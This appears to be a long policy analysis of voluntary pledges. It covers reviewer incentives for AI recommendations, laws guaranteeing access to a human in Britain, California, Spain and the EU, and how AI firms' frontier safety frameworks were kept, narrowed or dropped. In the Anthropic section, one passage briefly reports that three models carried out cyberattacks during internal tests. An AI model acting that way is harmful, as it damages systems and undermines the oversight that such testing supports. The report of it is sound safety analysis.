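Let p be the probability that the software is wrong. Careful review costs the reviewer c in time and effort and always catches a mistake, while a careless reviewer catches none. The company cannot observe effort, so it pays a reward, R, for each decision that turns out to be correct. A careful reviewer always earns R but bears the cost c. A careless one earns R whenever the software is right, which happens with probability 1 − p. Being careful pays only if

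R − c ≥ (1 − p)R, which simplifies to R ≥ c/p

If careful review always takes effort the reviewer values at $1, the reward must be $10 per case when the software is wrong 10% of the time, $100 when it is wrong 1% of the time, and $1,000 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time.

Suppose each mistake costs the company $5,000. At an error rate of 1%, careful review would save an average of $50 per case, far more than the $1 of effort it takes. But the company would have to pay $100 per case to get careful review, so accepting the mistakes costs less.

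Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved that no payment scheme based only on the accuracy of the final decisions avoids this problem, including bonuses for overall accuracy and random spot checks. Spot checks fail because the software got most of the checked cases right, so a careless reviewer usually passes. But when the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the minimum payment they proved for these more elaborate schemes rises by only half for a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, compared with tenfold for simple rewards.

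The model assumes that reviewers care only about pay and effort, and that the company cannot fine them. A doctor may also care about patients or fear losing a medical licence, and the prospect of dismissal works much like a fine. The company can also partly observe effort by recording how long each file stays open. For these reasons, it should be able to pay less for attention than the formula suggests. But the model also assumes that the company finds out which decisions were wrong, and an insurer may never learn about a mistaken denial if the patient doesn't appeal.

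Knowledge at Wharton's summary of Bastani and Cachon's research lists three ways a company might respond. It can delay adopting better AI, let the AI decide alone and accept some failures, or choose less reliable AI that keeps people alert. A company that has promised human decisions can also comply in name only, by keeping the reviewers but no longer paying them to stay attentive.

Yin and colleagues propose that the company occasionally give reviewers a case in which it has deliberately made the software's recommendation wrong, and pay them a bonus if they catch the error. If one case in 20 contains a planted error and the bonus is $20, a careful reviewer earns an extra $1 per case on average. That covers the $1 of effort no matter how rarely the software makes real mistakes. The company then pays about what the effort of careful review is worth, so an insurer that wanted to keep its pledge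 could probably afford to.

### What "solely" means in Europe

European law requires human involvement in some decisions, whether or not a company has promised it. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where automation is necessary for a contract or the person explicitly consents. In those two cases, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

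A company could try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. European data protection regulators anticipated this and advised that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had removed drivers after software flagged them for possible fraud. The court found that Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic.

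The most important ruling concerned a German woman who was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A loan officer's signature therefore does not necessarily take a case outside the rule on automated decisions. By the same reasoning, a tool like nH Predict might also count as making the decision, although UnitedHealth denies that its doctors rely on it. Courts still need evidence of how much people depend on the software, and the applicant usually has none.

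### How to tell whether the promise holds

Time per case is the easiest evidence to collect. Reviewers who average 1.2 seconds per case cannot be reading the medical files. A longer time proves less, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. An average can also mislead if a few difficult cases take an hour and the rest take seconds, so a company should report the share of decisions made faster than anyone could read the file.

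The overrule rate is harder to interpret. In the table below, each reviewer handles 10,000 recommendations.

| Reviewer | Mistakes by the software | Mistakes caught | Good recommendations rejected | Overrule rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the files | 500 | 400 | 100 | 5% |
| Rejects one in 20 at random to meet a target | 500 | 25 | 475 | 5% |
| Accepts almost everything | 500 | 25 | 5 | 0.3% |
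| Reads the files, with better software | 20 | 16 | 14 | 0.3% |

If reviewers rarely overrule the software, they may be inattentive or the software may be good. A company can also produce a respectable overrule rate by setting a quota. The rate is most useful when it changes. If it falls by half just after managers double the caseload, better software probably isn't the reason.

Planting errors among the decisions people review is a direct way to measure their attention. If reviewers catch 160 out of 200 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between about 74% and 86%. An auditor would have to recheck around 20,000 decisions to find 200 real mistakes by software that is wrong 1% of the time. The planted cases must look genuine, or reviewers will learn to spot them. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing past mistakes that people have already corrected. An insurer would have to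 withdraw each planted case before a letter reached the patient. Someone outside the company should choose the cases so that managers cannot make them easy.

If reviewers caught a high share of bad recommendations, rejected few good ones, and had enough time to read the files, that would be strong evidence that a company is keeping its promise. Insurers could start with the figures on review time, since Cigna was already counting each doctor's cases every month.

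## Laws that require access to a person

No insurer has to publish those review times, and a company that promises to answer its phone can usually withdraw the promise at any time. Governments have begun to replace some of these promises with legal duties. In 2026 a European right to human help with financial contracts took effect, California passed a law on customer service, and Britain announced that it would legislate on face-to-face banking. Spain gave companies until late December to meet a limit on telephone waiting times.

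If a law requires every insurer to staff a helpline, none can lawfully undercut the others with the $18 a year per customer it would save by closing its own. But the law works only if it covers all the serious rivals and the expected fine exceeds the savings from breaking it. If a firm would save $2.5 million by closing its helpline and had a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $25 million.

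A legal minimum also stops firms from using access to a person as a selling point. Once every firm must provide it, a firm can charge extra only for something better, such as a shorter wait.

### Britain turns from promises to a duty

The British government said that branches were a commercial matter for banks. Six months later, by May 2026, it had commissioned a review from Richard Lloyd. Retail Banker International reported that the Treasury intended to use a forthcoming bill to give itself the power to act quickly on the findings.

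The Independent Review, published on 16 November 2026, found that more than four million adults use in-person banking at least occasionally, including three million who rely on it regularly. It called the harm from lost services "material and recurring". Some people had lost money or taken risks because they could not get help. The review suggested that part of the need was hidden because friends and relatives were doing people's banking for them. After considering voluntary measures and the existing rules, it concluded that a new legal duty was the best option.

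Voluntary measures had not stopped access from shrinking. HM Treasury's *Government commits to safeguard face-to-face banking* (2026) cites figures from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British banks. The share of the population living within three miles of a branch of one of the larger banks or building societies fell from 87% in 2022 to 79.6% by 2025, a drop equivalent to about five million people. Nationwide kept its branch promise for most of that time, so one firm can keep its word while customers as a whole lose access.

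The law already protected access to cash, which shaped what banks provided in place of branches. Which? (2026) told the review that legislation covered only withdrawals and deposits, while shared banking hubs depended on voluntary commitments. The government acknowledged in a statement recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 14th May 2026* (2026) that the cash rules also determine where hubs go. A town with enough places to get cash can therefore lose its last branch without qualifying for a hub, even if people there need help after a death in the family.

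The review recommends that larger providers of current accounts find and fill gaps in face-to-face banking in each area, under FCA supervision. Banks could test new arrangements in 2027, before the rules take effect in 2028. The government accepted the central recommendation on the day of publication, but HM Treasury still has to decide what counts as "reasonable access" to each kind of service. Which banks the duty covers matters just as much for competition, because a duty that fell only on banks with branches would leave large app-only rivals with their cost advantage and might increase it.

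### California's fifteen minutes

California's AB 1609, which the governor signed on 28 September 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationally. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), a covered firm must give customers a simple way to ask for a person on every customer service channel, at least during business hours. It must then make a "good faith effort" either to connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes or to give them an appointment within one business day for an agent to contact them. Once an agent has answered, the firm must try to keep any further hold under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour.

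The law requires firms to try to connect callers quickly, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. A firm complies by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed and intended to achieve compliance, so a 40-minute wait isn't necessarily illegal. The duty to offer a way of asking for a person is stricter because the good-faith wording doesn't apply to it, so callers should no longer need a list like Paul English's to find out which key to press.

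The callback may matter more than the 15-minute limit. A firm could comply by booking every caller an appointment for the next business day, which would suit someone with a billing question but not someone whose card a thief is using.

Only public prosecutors can enforce the law. The maximum fine is $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but the text does not specify whether each neglected customer counts as a separate violation. If so, neglecting 10,000 customers could cost a firm almost $100 million. If all the customers neglected in a month count as one violation, the fine would be about the monthly cost of one agent.

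The law exempts credit reporting agencies, most hospital communications, lines used only for business customers, and telephone and water services that comply with their own regulator's rules. It does not cover free services, and it excuses firms during emergencies and outages. A firm that has no telephone service on 1 January 2027 does not have to offer it, provided that customers can promptly reach a person another way. A firm already considering closing its phone line therefore has a reason to do so before that date.

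Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur's original bill was tougher, requiring access to a person within five minutes (Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, 2026). In April he added the good-faith wording, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) described as "significantly reducing the compliance burden".

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) said the bill targeted businesses that provide customer service "in name only", which is close to a definition of nominal compliance. But the committees were responding to complaints about chatbots and long waits, and did not examine whether companies had kept earlier promises. The bill's sponsor, the Communications Workers of America union, also wanted to protect jobs. California's law is therefore weaker evidence that governments have lost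 faith in voluntary pledges than the British review is.

### A narrow European right and a stricter Spanish law

The European right to reach a person comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023), which applies from 19 June 2026 and concerns financial services that people buy at a distance, such as a loan taken out online. This right is narrower than some headlines suggested. For example, Wilson (2026) reported in *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot* that shoppers would soon be able to speak to someone by phone.

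If the seller uses a chatbot or automated advice, the customer can ask for a person to explain how the contract would affect their finances, according to a summary by the European Parliament. Lexgo, a legal news service, says this right applies before the customer signs, and afterwards only where it is justifiable. Other EU rules can take precedence for particular services. The directive therefore lets someone who doesn't understand a loan offer insist on a person, but it doesn't cover a missing parcel. Ireland's finance minister signed the national rules on 3 July, two weeks after the start date, according to the Meath Chronicle's *New law gives consumers right to speak to human instead of chatbot* (2026).

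Spain's customer-service law is broader and stricter. It took effect in December 2025 and gave companies a year to adapt. It applies to large companies and to suppliers of basic services such as water and energy. Customers can ask for a person, and when they ask by telephone, companies must answer 95% of those requests within three minutes on average.

The call centre that cut its staff from 14 to seven after AI took the easy calls shows how much these limits differ. It still receives 50 calls an hour, and each takes eight minutes. The table uses the same queueing assumptions as before.

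| Agents | Callers waiting over 3 minutes (Spain's limit) | Over 5 minutes (California's original bill) | Over 15 minutes (California's final law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 76% | 70% | 46% |
| 8 | 32% | 23% | 4% |
| 9 | 13% | 7% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 5% | 2% | 0.03% |

One more agent would let the centre meet California's limit for nearly everyone, and three more would bring it to about the Spanish standard. Even then it would employ four fewer people than before it introduced AI. A time limit can therefore correct a badly planned staffing cut and still leave the firm much of its saving. But this calculation assumes a steady flow of calls. If calls doubled for an hour, they would require more than 13 agents, and ten could not keep up.

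### Why rivals cannot simply agree to keep their staff

Competing firms could break competition law if they agreed to keep their helplines staffed so that none could undercut the others. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains a similar ban. If insurers agreed not to offer a cheaper automated service, for example, customers would lose a choice and prices could stay high.

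American courts have been unsympathetic to the argument that competition lowers quality. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that the society could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

European law is more permissive, because it allows some agreements between competitors that benefit consumers enough to make up for the lost competition. In 1999 the European Commission let manufacturers agree to stop making and importing the least efficient washing machines, since buyers would save on electricity. But in 2015 the Dutch competition authority objected to a plan by supermarkets and poultry producers to sell only chicken raised to higher welfare standards. It estimated that the improvements would cost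 €1.46 a kilo and that shoppers valued them at 82 cents. An agreement to keep helplines staffed could face the same test, and the firms would have trouble defending it if customers valued access to a person at less than it cost.

A firm can still make a pledge on its own, and American companies are allowed to lobby together for a law that binds them all. If they were caught in a prisoner's dilemma, such a law would leave them better off, and at least some should have asked for one. In June, the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed unions and the campaign group TechEquity as the bill's supporters, while more than 20 business groups opposed it. These groups may have disliked the fines or the drafting more than the idea. Still, their opposition suggests that large companies want the freedom to automate and do not feel forced into it by rivals.

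### The case against a legal duty

Business groups in California mainly objected to the cost. The state's chamber of commerce, writing in June for a coalition of 19 organisations, argued that consumers would end up paying (CalChamber, 2026). That is probably right, because firms can more easily raise prices when a law raises costs for all of them. Lloyd made the same point about bank customers in Britain. In the earlier insurance example, the extra cost was $6 a year per customer if each took one question to a person.

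People who never call would pay part of that $6. But the law would prevent a rival from attracting them with a cheaper plan that has no human support. The phone company's frequent callers ended up paying £40 each because other customers left for such a plan. Whether infrequent callers should subsidise frequent ones is a political choice, much like making safe drivers share some costs with risky ones.

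CalChamber also warned that time limits would make agents rush and prevent firms from putting urgent calls first. It said firms might have to staff for their busiest hour all day. The callback option addresses much of this, since a firm can take fraud calls at once and book the rest for a quieter time. The coalition had asked for 48 hours to return calls and got one business day. It also wanted firms to receive a warning and a chance to fix the problem before any fine, but the final law does not provide either.

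Some objections led to changes. The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticised the original five-minute limit as too rigid, and legislators dropped it. The Business Software Alliance's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer service chatbots* (2026) still opposed the bill in late August because it might cover services sold to other businesses. The final text exempts lines used only for such services.

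InternetWorks, another opponent, predicted that companies would replace chatbots with help pages and forums. That prediction is somewhat more plausible because the final law excludes email, web forms and voicemail from the 15-minute limit. A company could make its contact form prominent and its chat window hard to find, though it would still have to post its phone number clearly if it has one.

The revenue threshold also means that a fully automated newcomer with revenue of $490 million can undercut a rival with $510 million that must employ people. Exempting small firms is reasonable because a basic team costs them more per customer, but the newcomers most likely to start without any staff will often be below the threshold. The law would apply to them only after they had taken many customers from their rivals.

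Token compliance is harder to prevent. CalChamber asked whether any live representative would do, or only one who could resolve the problem. The final law defines an agent as a natural person who provides customer service or support for the firm. It does not require the agent to be able to resolve problems or to work in the United States. A firm could therefore offer token compliance by paying someone abroad to answer after 14 minutes and read out the software's reply.

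A firm could meet the 15-minute limit while most callers gave up and went back to the chatbot. In a company's survey of 594 consumers, quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than use an AI assistant immediately, but only about 13% of all respondents said they would wait 11 minutes or more.

A legal duty could also preserve a service that fewer people are using. The Independent Review expected a significant minority to need face-to-face banking for the foreseeable future, but said that better digital and telephone services could reduce their number. A law that protected particular branches would force banks to keep them open even if hardly anyone came. A duty to provide reasonable access could let banks use shared hubs or visiting staff instead, but banks and customers would disagree about what is reasonable.

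### What is known about compliance

These laws are too new for there to be much evidence of their effects. The European right has applied for less than six months, Spain's adjustment period is about to end, and Britain has yet to set its standards. In California, companies are still preparing. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building transfers to human agents into their AI products. Zendesk has also stopped charging for conversations that a person finishes. This removes a small cost of handing a customer over, but the firm using the software still has to employ someone to take the call.

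Compliance in California may remain hard to measure even after January, because the law does not require firms to publish their waiting times. In May, a coalition opposing the bill asked how the attorney general would measure or audit a "good faith effort" (CalChamber, 2026). Prosecutors could ask for a firm's call records, including how many people asked for an agent and how many gave up before reaching one. Otherwise, they will depend on complaints from customers, who know only how long their own calls took.

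## How AI companies' safety commitments have held so far

A frontier safety framework consists mostly of if-then promises. An AI company names a capability it considers dangerous, such as helping someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon. It tests its models for that capability and promises stronger safeguards once a model has it. Some safeguards stop customers from misusing the model, such as software that blocks questions about growing a pathogen. Others stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who has them can run the model without the safeguards.

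The most expensive promise to keep is usually the promise to delay a model until its safeguards are ready. If the model is ready in March and the safeguards in June, the company must either hold the model back for three months while its rivals sell theirs or break the promise.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The promise had no end date. Anthropic (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

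Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full assessments of its models from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize the frequency of tests over their quality. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one.

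In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its level-three security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who tries to steal a model's weights. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that the biological threat came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to result from someone finding a way around the safeguards than from theft.

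Anthropic put the level-three safeguards into effect that same month as a precaution, although it was not certain that its models had crossed the threshold. It therefore kept its promise the first time doing so was expensive. But it had just relaxed the security standard, and outsiders cannot tell whether it would have met the earlier one on time.

### The 2026 rewrite

The largest change came on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes it to a "collective action problem", arguing that the danger to society depends on what all AI developers do. If one paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for, so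 it withdrew the promise before any rival had tested it.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks every company should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. The table lists three of the four capabilities that the July version covers.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
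|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as those of May 2025 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams cannot cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model |
| Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply safeguards of the same strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | Safeguards that would stop even well-funded teams |
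| Dramatically speeding up AI research | Research into stronger security, complete records of AI development, alignment tests and published reports | Safeguards that would stop leading states and the company's own staff, including its chief executive |

Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation in the first row continuously. In the other two rows, its plan falls short of what it says safety would require. For new weapons, it recommends security at roughly level four of the research organisation RAND's five-level scale, but promises only to extend its existing level of protection.

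Anthropic also replaced some fixed requirements with public goals, listed in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It calls these goals "not hard commitments," promises to grade its own progress, and says it will try to avoid weakening a goal merely because it cannot reach it. It must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it considers the risk worth taking.

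### When Anthropic still promises to wait

Appendix A of the policy contains three commitments that Anthropic calls competitor-contingent, meaning they depend on what its rivals are doing. The last row of the table describes a situation that the appendix does not cover.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
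| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for safety | To delay until it matches or exceeds their precautions |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

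The appendix does not cover the situation in which keeping a promise to pause would hurt the company most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside the appendix, but it could still decide against it.

The promise to match careful rivals is also hard to trigger, because it applies only if every close competitor has strong safeguards. Suppose four competitors are close behind, and each independently has an 80% chance of having strong safeguards. All four would have them only 41% of the time. Even then, Anthropic would need strong evidence about each one, and it decides for itself whether the evidence is strong enough. It acknowledges that it will often lack the information and have to use its judgement.

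A "highly capable" model is one that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic has had trouble defining that threshold. In February, a model crossed it by being able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. By July, the threshold was either a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that was probably due to automation. If a combined measure of AI systems' computing power and efficiency normally improved ninefold in a year, a doubled pace would mean an 81-fold improvement.

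The July revision also settled a point in Anthropic's favour by specifying that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but only offset a slowdown elsewhere, leaving overall progress constant. This autumn Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. That counts against the suspicion that a company which keeps rewriting its threshold never means to reach it.

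It also means that the commitments in Appendix A may now apply. The one about having a lead probably does not, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Whether the one about careful rivals applies depends on Anthropic's opinion of every competitor at the frontier. The consequence for outside review is more definite. If a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge it, at least one independent reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish comments. Outsiders will be able to check this with the next report, due by February 2027.

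### Why Anthropic changed its mind, and what critics say

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such a study ended. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade others to act. Second, governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, the safeguards it had envisaged for later levels might be impossible for one company to build. In its report on protecting model weights, RAND describes its highest security level as "currently not possible" and says that reaching it will probably take help from national security agencies.

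Anthropic says it could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. This is a fair defence, since meeting easy levels would have been compliance in name only.

The argument about the pace of the race is weaker, because any company could make it. Suppose three developers each believe they are the most careful. Each can conclude that pausing would let a less careful company take the lead, so none pauses, although all three might have preferred to go slower. The argument also depends on rivals continuing at the same speed. A pause by a leading company might alarm governments or make it easier for others to stop.

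Critics outside the company go further. More than 100 people protested at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading in November, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. The speakers included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Some of the safety researchers who have broken with the company argue that it has pushed the whole industry closer to self-improving AI. On that view, how fast Anthropic develops AI matters more than the wording of its policy.

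In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends what he calls a "Race to the Top". He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field.

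The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 supports him to some extent. But recruits talking to Google can praise only what they can see of Anthropic, such as a published policy or an unusual research team, and they can't see how thorough its internal tests are.

### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic was the first of the three companies to let its safeguards depend on its rivals. In a footnote to the October 2024 version of its policy, it said it might lower its required safeguards if another leading developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones. Google DeepMind added a similar clause to the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described certain safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, arguing that they would do little for society unless every relevant company used them, and said its own adoption might depend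 on whether others adopted them too.

OpenAI followed in April 2025 with a new version of its Preparedness Framework, under which it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

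These conditions make OpenAI's clause easier to check than Google DeepMind's, because lowering safeguards without an announcement would break a definite promise. The clause could still start a gradual decline in safeguards, even if no company copies the least careful one. For example, if OpenAI's safeguards rate 80 out of 100 and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 40, OpenAI could drop to 60 and still be more protective than the rival. Another company that had promised to match OpenAI may then also drop to 60.

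All three companies therefore added such a clause within about six months. They watch one another closely and the political climate changed for all of them at once, so the three decisions shouldn't be treated as independent. In early 2026 Anthropic wrote that governments had come to prioritize competitiveness and economic growth.

### How companies scored on their 2023 pledges

In 2023, before most of the frameworks existed, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, including promises to test their systems before release and to protect their model weights. Sixteen companies eventually joined. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and looked for public evidence that each company had met each item.

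OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven of the 16 disclosed nothing on this and scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company protects its model weights. The company may still protect them, and may have good reasons not to describe its defences to potential thieves. The scores also depend on how much a company publishes, which could favour large companies with policy teams that write long documents. Still, the study shows that two years after the companies made these commitments, an outsider could not tell whether most of them had kept the one about security.

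### Commitments kept at a cost

The clearest case of a company losing business because of its restraint came in February 2026. The US Defense Department wanted permission to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits.

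The refusal came in the same week that Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause. It put a limited part of Anthropic's business at risk, and the company knew roughly what it stood to lose. A pause could last for years, and Anthropic might lose its place among the leading developers. So the refusal shows that Anthropic will give up revenue for a principle, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do if its whole position were at stake.

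OpenAI reportedly paused a training run in August 2026 under its own framework. If so, the pause is closer to what the early frameworks described than the refusal over weapons was, because OpenAI would have stopped work when its own rules required it. The cost would depend on how long the pause lasted and whether OpenAI had other models to train in the meantime.

Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. It postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Constantin reports that Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better software for blocking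 misuse, and that it is moving more than 100 people to safety and security work.

If the leading companies are three months apart, six weeks is almost half the gap. Investors did not seem to mind, though. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have thought a safer model would be worth more, or been reacting to weekend rumours of a breakthrough in code-breaking. Nobody outside the company can say how much sooner the model would have been ready.

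The delay also doesn't obviously count as keeping a promise, since Amodei chose it and nothing in Appendix A clearly required it. Anthropic is trying out another voluntary delay, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Amodei suggests that a law should require all companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days for a significantly more powerful model, which is more than four times as long.

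Smaller commitments have held up well. Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, within six months of the first one, and included unfavorable findings. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that the company raised its rating for one group of hazards from "very low" to "low", partly because three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

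Anthropic also met one of its roadmap goals early. It had given itself until 1 January 2027 to build an internal method of defeating its biological and chemical safeguards that worked at least as well as the outside testers it pays. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished in October, after comparing an automated system with what those testers had found between April and September. Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself, but the goal was specific enough that the company could have missed it.

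### What the law already requires

Laws now cover some of these voluntary promises. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice sets out one way to comply. Both GovAI and Anthropic say the companies' own frameworks helped shape these rules.

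The California law makes it harder for a developer to ignore its framework but not much harder to change it, since the developer only has to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. The law also does not set how safe models must be or when a company must pause. The fine is small enough that a company that would earn more than $1 million by releasing a model early would come out ahead even if it were certain to be caught, unless the harm to its reputation or a later lawsuit cost it more.

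Anthropic meets these requirements through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. California therefore may not be able to enforce the promises in Appendix A. A prosecutor would first have to show that the company had repeated them in the compliance framework or had misled the public about them.

Amodei wants Congress to go much further and pass a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing, and evaluators working inside the companies, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. The business groups that opposed California's customer-service bill didn't ask for regulation like this, so at least one AI company is behaving more like a firm that feels trapped by its rivals than those groups did. A law written partly by the leading company could also favor that company, and whether this one would depends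 on its details.

### Kept, narrowed or dropped

The table applies the four possible outcomes of a pledge to the main commitments.

| Commitment | Outcome so far | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards lag (2023) | Narrowed in 2024 and again in 2026 | First allowed weaker safeguards if a rival lacked them; now survives only in limited situations, and not in a close race with a careless rival |
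| Anthropic: define the next level's tests in advance | Dropped in 2025 | Anthropic withdrew it openly |
| Anthropic: level-three safeguards | Kept | Introduced in May 2025, after the company had narrowed the security standard |
| Anthropic: Risk Report every three to six months | Kept | Reports in February and August 2026 |
| Anthropic: no use in fully autonomous weapons | Kept | The company lost government business |
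| OpenAI: safeguards for high-risk models | Narrowed in 2025 | May now depend on what rivals release |
| OpenAI: stop work when its framework requires it | Reportedly kept | Paused a training run in August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind: safeguards at dangerous capability levels | Narrowed in 2025 | Adoption of some may depend on other companies |
| Sixteen companies: protect model weights (2023) | Unknown for most | No public evidence from 11 of them |

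None of the commitments in the table has clearly been kept in name only. That may be because the companies are honest, or because this is the hardest outcome to detect. A developer could run every test its framework requires but give its staff three days instead of three weeks, and the published summary might look much the same. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, which could catch a test that was never run. But the review covers procedure, not "substantive outcomes", so a hurried test could pass.

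Anthropic has more entries in the table than its rivals, mainly because it has published more promises and a record of every change to them. A company that promised less would have fewer entries under "dropped", so the number of those entries is weak evidence of how safe a company is.

### The joint pledges of 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the six signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Some reports name xAI's owner, SpaceX, instead. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

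The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some in early December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The last column below covers whether anyone outside the companies could tell if they had met each deadline.

| Deadline | Commitment | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company describes the team |
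| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, if the company or the auditor says so |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes |
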